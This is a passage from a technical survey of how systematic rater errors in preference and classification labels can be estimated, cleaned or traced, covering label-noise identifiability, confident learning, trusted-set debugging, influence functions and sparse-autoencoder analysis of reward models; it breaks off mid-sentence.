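The obvious remedy is to let the error rate vary from pair to pair, but this makes the errors harder to estimate. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains that with two possible labels, a fixed matrix has four entries, each a single number, whereas each entry in an item-dependent matrix is a function of everything the item contains. To make the problem tractable, the paper attaches a confidence score to each label. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists other assumptions that researchers have used, such as that the error rate is capped or that errors depend only on parts of the item.

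*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) examines when annotators' error rates can be estimated. With one label per item, they generally can't be. Suppose items of a certain kind receive the label "A" 70% of the time. A might always be correct, with raters erring 30% of the time. Or A might be correct for 70% of the items, with raters erring on 10% of those items and 23.3% of the rest. A third possibility, which matters more for systematic error, is that A is always wrong and raters choose it 70% of the time anyway.

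Three labels per item are provably both necessary and sufficient to identify the item's error rates, provided that the labels are independent given the item and its correct label, and carry some information about the truth. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) derives a general requirement of $2C-1$ labels for $C$ categories, which is also three when there are two categories. Examples known to be correctly labeled offer an alternative, since the error rate on an item can be measured directly when its correct label is certain.

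The three-label result holds only if both labels have some chance of being correct, given the information the method has about the item. A single question with a fixed answer does not meet this condition. If 62% of raters choose Luganville, asking a thousand more will confirm the 62% but won't show whether most raters are right or wrong. The method has to pool the question with others that mislead raters in the same way but have different correct labels, so somebody must know which questions those are.

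Liu and colleagues note that when each item has only one label, some methods also use the labels of its two nearest neighbours, the items with the most similar features. This works if all three items share the same correct label. In earlier image experiments they cite, more than 99% of items met this condition when the features came from a network trained on clean labels, and around 80% did when the network was trained on noisy ones. The method may work less well on preference pairs. If the nearest neighbours of the Vanuatu pair are other pairs with one hedged and one confident answer, their labels will probably contain the same mistake.

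*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses similarity, rather than estimated error rates, to decide which examples to leave out. Its method, SelectiveRM, treats each example as a response with a score, not as a pair. A fixed language model converts every response to a vector. SelectiveRM then compares each recorded example with each of the reward model's current predictions, adding the distance between their vectors to the mismatch between the recorded label and the predicted score. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method, to find the overall matching with the smallest total of these sums. Only a set fraction of the data has to be matched, so each training step leaves out the examples that would add most to the total, typically those whose labels clash with the labels of similar responses. The best fraction was roughly one minus the error rate, so a developer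 still needs an estimate of that rate.

Its evaluation used three public datasets, treated their existing labels as correct, and reversed some of those labels in the training data. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted scores (lower is better).

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
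| Best earlier method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The method improves substantially on no correction, but only slightly on the best earlier method. Most of the improvement comes from leaving examples out, since a version that did this without the response vectors reached 0.065 on HelpSteer. Language models trained on the resulting rewards also scored somewhat better on three safety tests. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the scores rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684.

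These results concern mistakes that the experimenters added. Any bias already in the original labels counted as correct in both training and testing, so a method would score better for preserving it. The paper acknowledges that the method relies on correctly labelled examples being more consistent with their neighbours than mislabelled ones, and that it could fail on errors that resemble a genuine pattern. If most raters prefer confident answers, the inconsistent examples would be those labelled by careful raters. SelectiveRM would then drop the geographer's labels for much the same reason that the Dawid-Skene method discounts them.

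### Labelling as measurement

Survey researchers and psychologists have long treated answers as imperfect measurements, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply their methods to annotation. Let $\mu_j$ be the truth about item $j$. Annotator $i$'s tendency to label it correctly on occasion $t$ is

$$\mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is within-person instability, such as a lapse from tiredness. A logistic or similar curve turns the sum into a probability. The three kinds of error have different remedies. Clearer items help with difficulty, training or replacing an annotator helps with a stable tendency, and a break may help with lapses.

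Chew and colleagues studied annotators' errors on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other and explained why. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. When the researchers treated the consensus label as correct, differences between items explained more of the variation in error than differences between annotators or occasions did. The odds of error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, but some of that link is automatic because the researchers had identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, differences between items nearly vanished and most of the variation was between annotators. They conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences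 in interpretation.

The framework attributes a mistake that annotators share to the item's difficulty, $\beta_j$. In one of Chew and colleagues' illustrations, for example, two annotators both misjudge a claim that coffee cures depression. But the truth $\mu_j$ and the difficulty $\beta_j$ both depend only on the item, so the labels can be used to estimate only their sum, however many people supply them. If the consensus is assumed to be the truth, a mistake that most annotators share counts as correct. Chew and colleagues also warn that having few annotators can make the components hard to tell apart, and that annotators who agree may share a rule of thumb, such as judging by how many words the two sentences have in common.

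### How much a richer model can absorb

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, a model in which a rater of ability $\alpha$ labels an item correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where $\beta$ measures how easy the item is. As $\beta$ falls to zero, even the best rater is left guessing. A negative $\beta$ could represent an item that misleads people, but reversing both the sign of $\beta$ and the item's correct label leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so the votes cannot show which items are misleading. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add guessing and a measure of how sharply an item separates good raters from poor ones. They call what their model recovers the consensus category, which is more modest and more accurate than calling it the truth.

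Such models can sometimes correct a mistake that everyone shares. In the earlier example, raters gave 1 point for correctness and 1.5 for a confident tone. A developer could collect all the pairs with one confident and one hedged answer, and record which of the two each rater chose. A rater picks the hedged answer 38% of the time when it is correct and only 8% of the time when it is wrong, so a vote for it is strong evidence that it is correct, even though hedged answers usually lose. If correct answers are equally likely to be hedged or confident, and two out of five raters choose the hedged one, it has an 88% chance of being correct. A Dawid-Skene model given these labels could learn the two rates and overrule the majority, even though all five raters favor confident answers and none of them is a geographer.

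This works only if the developer has thought of tone and sorted the pairs by it. The raters must also err independently once tone and correctness are fixed. If they also share a preference, say for longer answers, their votes will cluster by length too, and the method may find length as the hidden category instead of correctness. Correctness must also still influence their choices to some degree. The four raters in the earlier example followed tone alone, so once the pairs are sorted by tone, their votes carry no information about correctness. That leaves the geographer as the only informative rater, and the method needs three.

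A richer error model can therefore account for a systematic error that someone has already described, provided that the raters are otherwise independent. For an error that nobody has thought of, extra parameters mostly add ways to explain the same labels. Information from outside the pool of raters is more useful. In the geographer example, someone with an atlas could check ten of the pairs on which the geographer disagreed with all the other raters. They should find that the geographer was right on about nine, although the fitted model had put the odds against the geographer at 90,000 to 1 on each pair. Methods that rank individual labels by how suspect they are could reduce the amount of checking, but only if they direct it to the right pairs. Where the raters' choices reflect taste, there is no equivalent of the atlas to check them against.

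## Can data cleaning find wrong labels that agree with one another?

Data-cleaning methods pick out individual labels that are probably wrong, so that someone can check, delete or reverse them. Most train a model on the labels and then look for labels the model would not have predicted. This exposes scattered mistakes, but the model may learn to predict mistakes that follow a pattern, in which case the comparison won't reveal them.

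### Comparing labels with predictions

The simplest method ranks labels by their loss, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Suppose random slips reverse 20% of labels and the model learns to give the correct label a probability of 80%. Correct labels then have a loss of 0.22 and wrong ones a loss of 1.61, so a developer who checks the highest-loss labels first will find the wrong ones first.

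A network that has memorised a wrong label will predict it, so comparing the network's predictions with the labels won't reveal the error. Developers can avoid this with out-of-sample predictions. They split the data into, say, four parts, train a model on three, use it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use such predictions in a more elaborate way. A model may be surer about some classes than about others, so their algorithm sets a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for class $j$ is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ among the $n_j$ examples labelled $j$:

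$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \,\text{labelled}\, j} \hat p(j \mid x).$$

For each example, the algorithm then finds the classes whose predicted probability reaches that class's threshold. It takes the most probable of these as the probable correct label, or leaves the example out of the count if there are none. In one illustration, images labelled "dog" get an average probability of 80% for dog, and images labelled "fox" get an average of 60% for fox. An image labelled "fox" that gets 90% for dog passes only the dog threshold, so the algorithm counts it as a dog mislabelled as a fox. The algorithm enters the counts in a table of recorded labels against probable correct ones. The examples counted off the diagonal, where the two labels differ, are the suspected errors. A developer can delete them and train a new model on the rest.

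Confident learning can find some systematic errors. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles had the broader label "projectile". These images all have the same mistake, but presumably enough other missile images had the right label for the model to learn what a missile looks like. The algorithm's main assumption is that the chance of a particular mistake depends only on the correct class. Annotators may mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, but they must be equally likely to mistake any given leopard for a jaguar. Raters who judge by tone violate this assumption, because their mistakes depend on how the answers in a pair are written.

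### Errors made by people

Researchers have often tested cleaning methods on errors that they inserted at random. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, showed that this makes the task look too easy. They compared two methods, confident learning and ranking by loss, on real errors in a set of film reviews. Crowdworkers confirmed 41% of the errors that confident learning had flagged and 69% of those ranked highest by loss. Most of the difference arose because the ranking used a group of large language models, while confident learning used a much simpler model. Adding confident learning to the language models changed little.

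A test on errors made by people used tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech and crowdworkers had later labelled the same words. In one version of the data, 5% of the expert labels were replaced with labels from crowdworkers who disagreed with them. Another version used the crowd's majority label for every word, which differed from the expert label for 20% of the words. In each version, the number of labels flagged equalled the number of errors. In the version with 5% errors, 66% of the flagged labels were wrong, about 13 times the rate random selection would give. In the majority-label version, 48% were wrong, little more than twice the random rate.

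The drop occurred because the losses of human errors were spread widely and overlapped with those of correct labels, whereas randomly inserted errors had high losses that set them apart. Chong and colleagues attribute this difference to human mistakes being related to the text, which lets a model learn them.

Newer tests have not produced a method that avoids the problem. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many detectors on image and tabular data, with both artificial and real errors. No method was best in every test. The most reliable one averages the model's probabilities over all its passes through the training data, then compares the average for the recorded label with the highest average among the other labels. It needs no out-of-sample predictions because it uses the early passes, before the network has memorised wrong labels.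 But the experiments with digits showed that networks can learn regular mistakes in those passes too.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. One method trains eight reward models on the dataset and selects the pairs in which the chosen response's average lead over the rejected one is smallest, which amounts to selecting the pairs with the highest loss. Another takes six public reward models, trained on other data, and selects the pairs in which most of them score the rejected response higher. Yeh and Li removed the selected pairs or reversed their labels, trained a language model on the result, and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores (higher is better).

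| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Smallest leads removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Smallest leads reversed | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Outvoted pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Outvoted pairs reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Ranking by loss helped only slightly, even though Yeh and Li report its best result from four removal rates. Removing the outvoted pairs helped on every dataset. Reversing their labels usually did worse than removing the pairs, partly because many of the suspect pairs had a bad prompt, such as a bare greeting, rather than a wrong label.

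We can learn little about shared human errors from these scores. Yeh and Li point out that preference data has no answer key, so they could not measure how many wrong labels each method caught or how many correct ones it discarded. The scores came instead from a reward model, which may share the voters' biases. Fein and colleagues found a bias against hedging in reward models. If the voters had a strong enough form of this bias, they would remove pairs in which a rater had chosen a hedged correct answer over a confident wrong one. A scoring model with the same bias might count the removal as an improvement.

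### When the flagged labels are the correct ones

Cleaning can make the labels worse. Suppose each pair goes to only one of the five raters (the geographer and the four who follow tone), as is common in preference datasets. As before, the geographer is right 95% of the time, and the others pick the confident answer 95% of the time. The confident answer is correct in 60% of pairs, and the hedged one is correct in the rest. Overall, 66% of the labels are correct.

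Suppose the cleaning model can recognise tone but can't judge whether an answer's geography is right. In every pair, it learns to predict an 88% chance that the label favours the confident answer, because 88% of labels do. Labels favouring a confident answer then have a loss of 0.13 and those favouring a hedged answer a loss of 2.10, so all the labels favouring hedged answers go to the top of the list. These make up 12% of the data, and three-quarters of them are correct. Most of the correct ones came from the geographer. Reversing all the flagged labels would lower the share of correct labels in the dataset from 66% to 60%, and deleting them would lower it to 65%.

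Confident learning would do the same. If its two classes are "first answer better" and "second answer better", and the answers appear in random order, the threshold for both classes is 79%. The model gives the confident answer an 88% probability of being better, which exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm treats every label favouring a hedged answer as an error.

A model that had already learned some geography would do better. Its predictions could match how often raters choose the confident answer in each kind of pair, which is 95% of the time when that answer is correct and 77% when it is wrong. The threshold would then become 80%, and the algorithm would flag only the occasional slips in pairs where the confident answer is correct. It would not flag the geographer's labels, but it would also miss every label favouring a confident wrong answer, and these make up 31% of the dataset.

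Renaming the classes can let the algorithm find every error in the dataset. Suppose the developer suspects tone and relabels every pair as "confident answer better" or "hedged answer better". The thresholds become 89% for the first class and 19% for the second, because the model rarely gives hedged answers much probability, even in pairs whose label favours them. When the confident answer is wrong, the model gives it 77%, which is below its threshold, and gives the hedged answer 23%, which is above its threshold.

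| What the model knows | Classes | Labels flagged | Flagged labels that are wrong | Labels correct after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone only | Either | 12% | 25% | 60% |
| Tone and some geography | First / second | 3% | 100% | 69% |
| Tone and some geography | Confident / hedged | 34% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score in the last row is idealised because it assumes that the model's probabilities match the raters' behaviour exactly. It is consistent with a theorem by Northcutt and colleagues, which shows that confident learning finds every error if the probabilities are accurate enough, the errors depend only on the class, and each label is given at a higher rate to examples of its own class than to examples of any other class. Naming the classes by tone makes the errors depend only on the class. As with the Dawid-Skene model, though, the developer must already suspect that tone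 affects the labels, and the labels must depend partly on correctness. The cleaning model must also have learned some geography from another source.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a similar limit in scientific data that software extracts from published papers. If the software misreads a unit the same way in every paper that uses it, the wrong values can outnumber the right ones and shift the consensus. The paper concludes that no purely statistical detector can then distinguish the errors from correct values. It recommends checking values against the laws of physics or recording where each value came from. For preference labels, the equivalent of recording the source could be a record of who labelled each pair. This could show whether most of the suspect labels came from one person, who might have specialist knowledge, as a geographer would.

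### Validation data with the same errors

Developers normally test a trained model on validation data, which they set aside before training. If the validation labels come from the same raters who labeled the training data, they contain the same mistakes. In the geographer example, a model that always prefers the confident answer would match 88% of the validation labels, although it is right about only 60% of the pairs. A model that knew every capital would match only 66%, so a developer who chose between the two by validation score would pick the worse one.

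Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, produced this effect with images by inserting artificial errors into the training labels at several rates. When they put the same errors into the validation labels, measured performance stayed high even with 25% of the labels wrong, because the model had learned the errors and reproducing them counted as correct. They give few details of the experiment, but Chong and colleagues measured a similar gap with errors that people had made. A model trained on the crowd's majority labels for the tweets scored 89.3% against other crowd labels and 82.0% against the experts' labels. Chong and colleagues then ranked the validation and test labels by loss and corrected as many as there were errors. The measured score fell only to 88.5%, and accuracy against the experts' labels did not change.

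The same problem affects the tuning of the cleaning methods. Pickler and colleagues tuned their models on validation data with uncorrected labels, because developers rarely have corrected ones. This is mostly harmless when the errors are random, since the better model still tends to score higher. But if the errors are shared, tuning would favour models that have learned them more thoroughly and are therefore least likely to flag them.

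### Debugging with trusted items

A trusted set can break this circle because its labels do not have to agree with the rest. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, observe that systematic errors are much harder to detect than outliers because the data looks self-consistent. Their method, called DUTI, looks for the smallest set of label changes that would bring a model trained on the data into agreement with the trusted items. If $Y$ is the list of recorded labels and $Y'$ a proposed replacement, DUTI solves

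$$\min_{Y'}\ \text{distance}(Y', Y)$$

subject to two conditions. A model trained on $Y'$ must predict the trusted labels correctly, and it must also predict $Y'$ itself, so that the new labels are as self-consistent as the old ones were. Trying every combination of changes would take too long, so DUTI lets each label change by degrees and adds a penalty for every change. It lowers the penalty in steps, flags more labels at each step, and stops once it has flagged as many as an expert is willing to check.

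Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a school for wizards. The training data records each graduate's education, how magical their ancestry is, and whether the government hired them. The government has turned down well-educated graduates from non-magical families, and a model trained on the records learns to do the same. The researchers assume that a fair decision would depend only on education, and add two trusted graduates whose labels follow that rule. Two examples are far too few to train a model on, but DUTI can use them to find wrong labels in the records. To make the trained model agree with the two examples, DUTI has to change the labels of similar graduates, and those are the labels that reflect the prejudice.

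How far a correction spreads depends on which examples the model treats as similar. Suppose a developer checks ten geography pairs in an atlas and happens to pick ten in which the hedged answer is correct. If the model has learned to judge answers only by tone, DUTI can fit these pairs only by making the model prefer hedged answers in general, and it will flag correct labels along with wrong ones. Adding trusted pairs in which the confident answer is correct would rule out that solution, because only a model that can represent something about geography could then fit all the trusted pairs.

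DUTI also assumes that the learning algorithm has a single best solution for any given set of labels, which large neural networks do not have. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simpler models with simulated errors.

### Tracing trusted-set mistakes to training labels

Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, make a similar comparison practical for larger models. Instead of searching for a whole new set of labels, they estimate what would happen to the model's loss on the trusted set if one training example counted slightly more. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on training pair $i$ and $L$ the total loss on the trusted set. The influence of the pair is

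$$I(i) = -\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i ,$$

where $\nabla$ marks the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights raises a loss fastest. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Giving pair $i$ more weight pulls the model against $\nabla \ell_i$, the direction that would make its label less likely. The factor $H^{-1}$ converts this pull into a movement of the weights, and the product with $\nabla L$ gives the effect of that movement on the trusted set. A positive influence means that the pair makes the model worse on the trusted set, so its label is suspect.

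Consider a reward model with one adjustable number, the bonus for a confident tone. Every label favouring a confident answer pushes the bonus up. If the trusted set consists of pairs in which the hedged answer is correct, a higher bonus makes the model worse on all of them, so every such label has a positive influence, even when the confident answer is correct. A model with more weights can distinguish confident answers that are correct from those that are wrong, but only to the extent that it represents the difference.

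The Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) approximated its inverse and compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients took about 11 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds. Trying a different trusted set therefore takes little compute once the gradients are compressed. Other researchers compare activations instead of gradients.

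Min and colleagues added one bias at a time to 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. To add a length bias, they picked a fifth of the pairs and made the longer response the winner in each, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. To add a flattery bias, they had two language models rate how flattering each response was, then reversed 4.17% of labels to favour the more flattering response. They then trained a reward model on each altered dataset, starting from the open language model Llama-3-8B.

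The trusted set for length had 2,629 other pairs from Anthropic-HH in which the rater had chosen the shorter response. The set for flattery had 171 pairs in which the rater had chosen the less flattering one. No expert checked these labels, which came from the same pool of raters as the rest. They deserve more trust only because the suspected bias cannot explain them, since a preference for length would not lead a rater to choose the shorter response. Likewise, in the geographer example, labels that favour a hedged answer are correct 75% of the time, compared with 66% for all labels.

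Min and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair ranks above a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Ranking pairs by the reward model's confidence in their labels, equivalent to ranking by loss, reached 0.616 and 0.585. The other detectors that rank pairs by a score did slightly worse still.

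Even with an AUC of 0.80, a developer would have to check about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs to catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, and only one in seven of the checked pairs would be a reversed one. Some of the other pairs may have been mislabeled in the original data, though, so these figures may understate the method's usefulness.

In a test on unaltered data, Min and colleagues computed influence scores for the original labels. Four people then judged the 100 most suspect pairs alongside 100 random ones, without seeing the original labels. Two of the four had co-written the paper.

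| Pairs judged | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flattery: 100 most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Flattery: 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the best evidence here that a cleaning method can find systematic errors made by real raters. In several of the published examples, the raters had rejected a short, accurate answer in favour of a long one with factual mistakes. The method is much better suited to choosing pairs for review than to correcting them automatically, because reversing the labels of all 100 pairs flagged for length would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong.

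### The trusted set has to match the suspected error

In these experiments, the contents of the trusted set mattered far more than its size. Fifty pairs were enough to detect both biases, and detection improved little beyond 50 pairs for length and 100 for flattery. But when Min and colleagues replaced the length set with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.62. They chose both sets the same way, keeping only pairs in which the better response was shorter.

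The opposite selection from Anthropic-HH, using only pairs in which the rater had chosen the longer response, gave an AUC of 0.202. This is almost exactly as far below the 0.5 expected by chance as the original result was above it, so the method ranked the unaltered labels as more suspect than the reversed ones. In both cases the influence scores mainly measured which labels pushed the model towards longer responses, and the developer's choice of trusted set determined whether that push counted as an error.

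This also makes it hard to know when to stop reversing labels. Min and colleagues reversed the labels ranked most suspect for flattery and retrained the reward model. Reversing 6.26% of labels raised its accuracy on the trusted pairs from 55.6% to 71.9%, compared with 62.6% for a model trained on the unaltered data. They suggest that the reversals also removed flattery bias that was present before they added any. But the reversals may have overcorrected, since accuracy fell from 74% to 68% on pairs where raters had chosen the more flattering response. Accuracy on the trusted pairs can't show which explanation is right, because those pairs also determined which labels to reverse.

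A trusted set labelled by an expert can help even when nobody suspects a particular error. In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who rated responses from HelpSteer2 by combining scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The expert counted verbosity against a response, while the non-expert counted it in favour. The expert labelled only 432 pairs and the non-expert labelled 8,218. Min and colleagues used influence functions to sort the non-expert's labels into those that helped the model match the expert and those that hurt. They then used a simple classifier to work out from the four scores how the non-expert should change the weighting, and the new weighting increased agreement with the expert by 15.8%. Nobody had to guess in advance that verbosity was the problem, but there were only four scores to consider, and the simulation assumed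 that both raters gave every response the same four scores.

Real preference data has no such short list, so a developer who doesn't already suspect a particular bias would have to check pairs at random. If a bias affects one pair in a hundred, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of the affected pairs. A sample needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single wrong label among 300 would be easy to dismiss as a one-off mistake.

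## What do a trained model's internal features reveal about its labels?

Checking random pairs is a slow way to find a bias that nobody suspects, but a developer can also inspect the reward model trained on the labels. If the model has learned from the labels to give higher scores for a confident tone, its activations must differ between confident and hedged answers, and the score must depend on that difference. A list of the properties that the model distinguishes, with the effect of each on the score, could therefore include a bias that no one had thought of. Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to make such lists.

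### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. In a model with a billion parameters, this list might have 2,048 entries. A single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. The usual explanation, given by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, is that a network can represent more features than it has entries if the features have overlapping directions.

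A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Let $x$ be the activations for one token. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b,$$

where $z$ is a much longer list of feature strengths, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest of them and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset $b$ to make the rebuilt activations $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$. A typical autoencoder for a model of this size has 16,384 features and may use only 64 of them for any one token.

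*SteerRM* (2026) describes an alternative to TopK, which is to add a penalty $\lambda$ for every unit of feature strength. Suppose the activations had two entries, and the autoencoder had directions for hedging, (1, 0), place names, (0, 1), and apologies, (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations (0.6, 0.8) from 0.6 units of hedging and 0.8 units of place names, or from one unit of apology. The penalty is $1.4\lambda$ for the first description and $\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the second.

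This preference for short descriptions makes many features easy to interpret, but it can also merge properties that usually occur together. If nearly every hedged answer also contained an apology, using one feature for both would give a shorter description than using two. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders learn such combinations, and sometimes learn features that were not in the data.

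### Naming features and measuring their effects

The autoencoder doesn't name the features it finds. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do this. *SparseRM* (2025) lists names for features that help to separate truthful answers from false ones, including "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". The second name would fit either a feature that is active on false statements or one that is active when a writer calls something false.

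*BiasReducer* (2026) points out that a sparse decomposition alone does not determine which feature represents which property. Its method trains selected features to represent length, confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). This makes the feature names more reliable, but someone has to choose the biases in advance.

Knowing a feature's name is also not enough to determine whether it affects the score. To measure this, researchers set the feature's strength to zero, pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network, and record how much the output changes. This is slow for thousands of features, so they often estimate the change by multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient of the output with respect to that strength. In the Vanuatu example, correctness was worth 1 point and a confident tone 1.5. Switching off a feature for confidence would lower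 the confident wrong answer's score from 1.5 to 0 and leave the hedged correct answer's at 1. The predicted chance that a rater picks the correct answer would rise from 38% to 73%.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model in which each feature's effect on the score can be read directly. They cut off a language model at its middle layer, attached an autoencoder there, and computed the score by multiplying each feature's strength by its weight and adding the results, $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$. After training on about 80,000 preference pairs, a feature that GPT-4o described as calculations and programming had a small positive weight. A developer who found a large positive weight on confident assertions could lower it.

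### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

The clearest early demonstration of this approach is SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a 2024 technique. Its developers trained a simple classifier to predict people's professions from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Gender and profession coincided in the training data, so a rule based on gender fit the labels as well as one based on the person's work. On balanced data, where gender and profession were unrelated, the classifier's output matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62%.

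The developers then looked for the cause without using the balanced data. They trained autoencoders on several parts of the language model, estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's output, and read the passages that activated the 67 most influential ones. They judged that 55 of these concerned gender. Switching off those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on profession to 89%. When they also retrained the final layer on the original data, accuracy reached 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

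All the labels in this experiment were correct. A rule based on profession still fitted them after gender was removed, so retraining on the same labels was safe. That may not hold for preference data with systematic errors. Suppose a developer switches off the feature for confidence in a reward model and retrains it on the original labels. With the earlier bonuses, raters pick the correct answer 92% of the time when it is the confident one and 38% of the time when it is the hedged one. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, 65% of labels favour the correct answer, and a model that can now judge only by correctness will learn to prefer it. But if the correct answer is the hedged one in more than about 78% of pairs, most labels favour wrong answers, and the retrained model will learn to prefer those. The model could also come to rely on another property that often accompanies a confident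 tone, such as length.

SHIFT depends on someone recognising which features are irrelevant to the task. This was easy with gender, but it would be much harder to distinguish a feature that represents what is true from one that represents what well-informed people believe.

### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

SHIFT's developers had chosen the data themselves, so they knew to expect features for gender. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what people find when they don't know what to expect, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They studied older explanation methods, not autoencoders, but the difficulty of detecting an unknown spurious correlation is general.

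The researchers trained image models on data with a planted cue. In one dataset, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could recognise this group by the tag. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to images from other categories made it switch its answer to the cue's category more than 85% of the time.

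They then tried three kinds of explanation. Attribution maps highlight the parts of an image that affect the output. Concept scores measure how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user names. Influence functions, which are also used in data cleaning, rank training examples by how much they affected a prediction. When the user already suspected the tag or the stripes, attribution maps and concept scores could confirm it, but both did poorly on the blur. Attribution maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that ignored it. When the user did not suspect a particular cue and could only examine images without it, none of the methods reliably exposed a flawed model.

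Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants examined a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
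|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, attribution maps and concept scores lowered people's opinion of the flawed model only to neutral. The median rating fell below 3 only for people who had both a warning and concept scores. People shown influential training examples rated the sound and flawed models about the same. This fits the results of Min and colleagues, whose influence functions worked well when the trusted set already reflected the suspected bias.

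Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, reports that existing explanation methods also could not identify mislabelled training examples. The thesis proposes updating the model using an audit set, a small trusted set in which an expert has marked both the right answer for each example and the features that justify it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that explanations can contain substantial information about a model's reliance on an unknown cue, but often in a form that people do not notice. A list of named features might make that information easier to use, because a reader can recognise "hospital tag" on a list without having thought of it first. The tag would appear on the list only if the researchers had examined some images that contained it. This should matter less for preference data, since a bias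 that shaped many labels will appear in many of the pairs.

### Safety features in a reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to decide which preference labels to remove. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about whether a response was safe. They then trained an autoencoder on each reward model's activations, using general text first and the preference data second. For the preference data, they used only the activations at the last token of each sentence, because these tend to reflect the whole sentence.

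To find the features that mattered for safety, they compared each feature's total strength in the chosen responses, $h_i^+$, with its total in the rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

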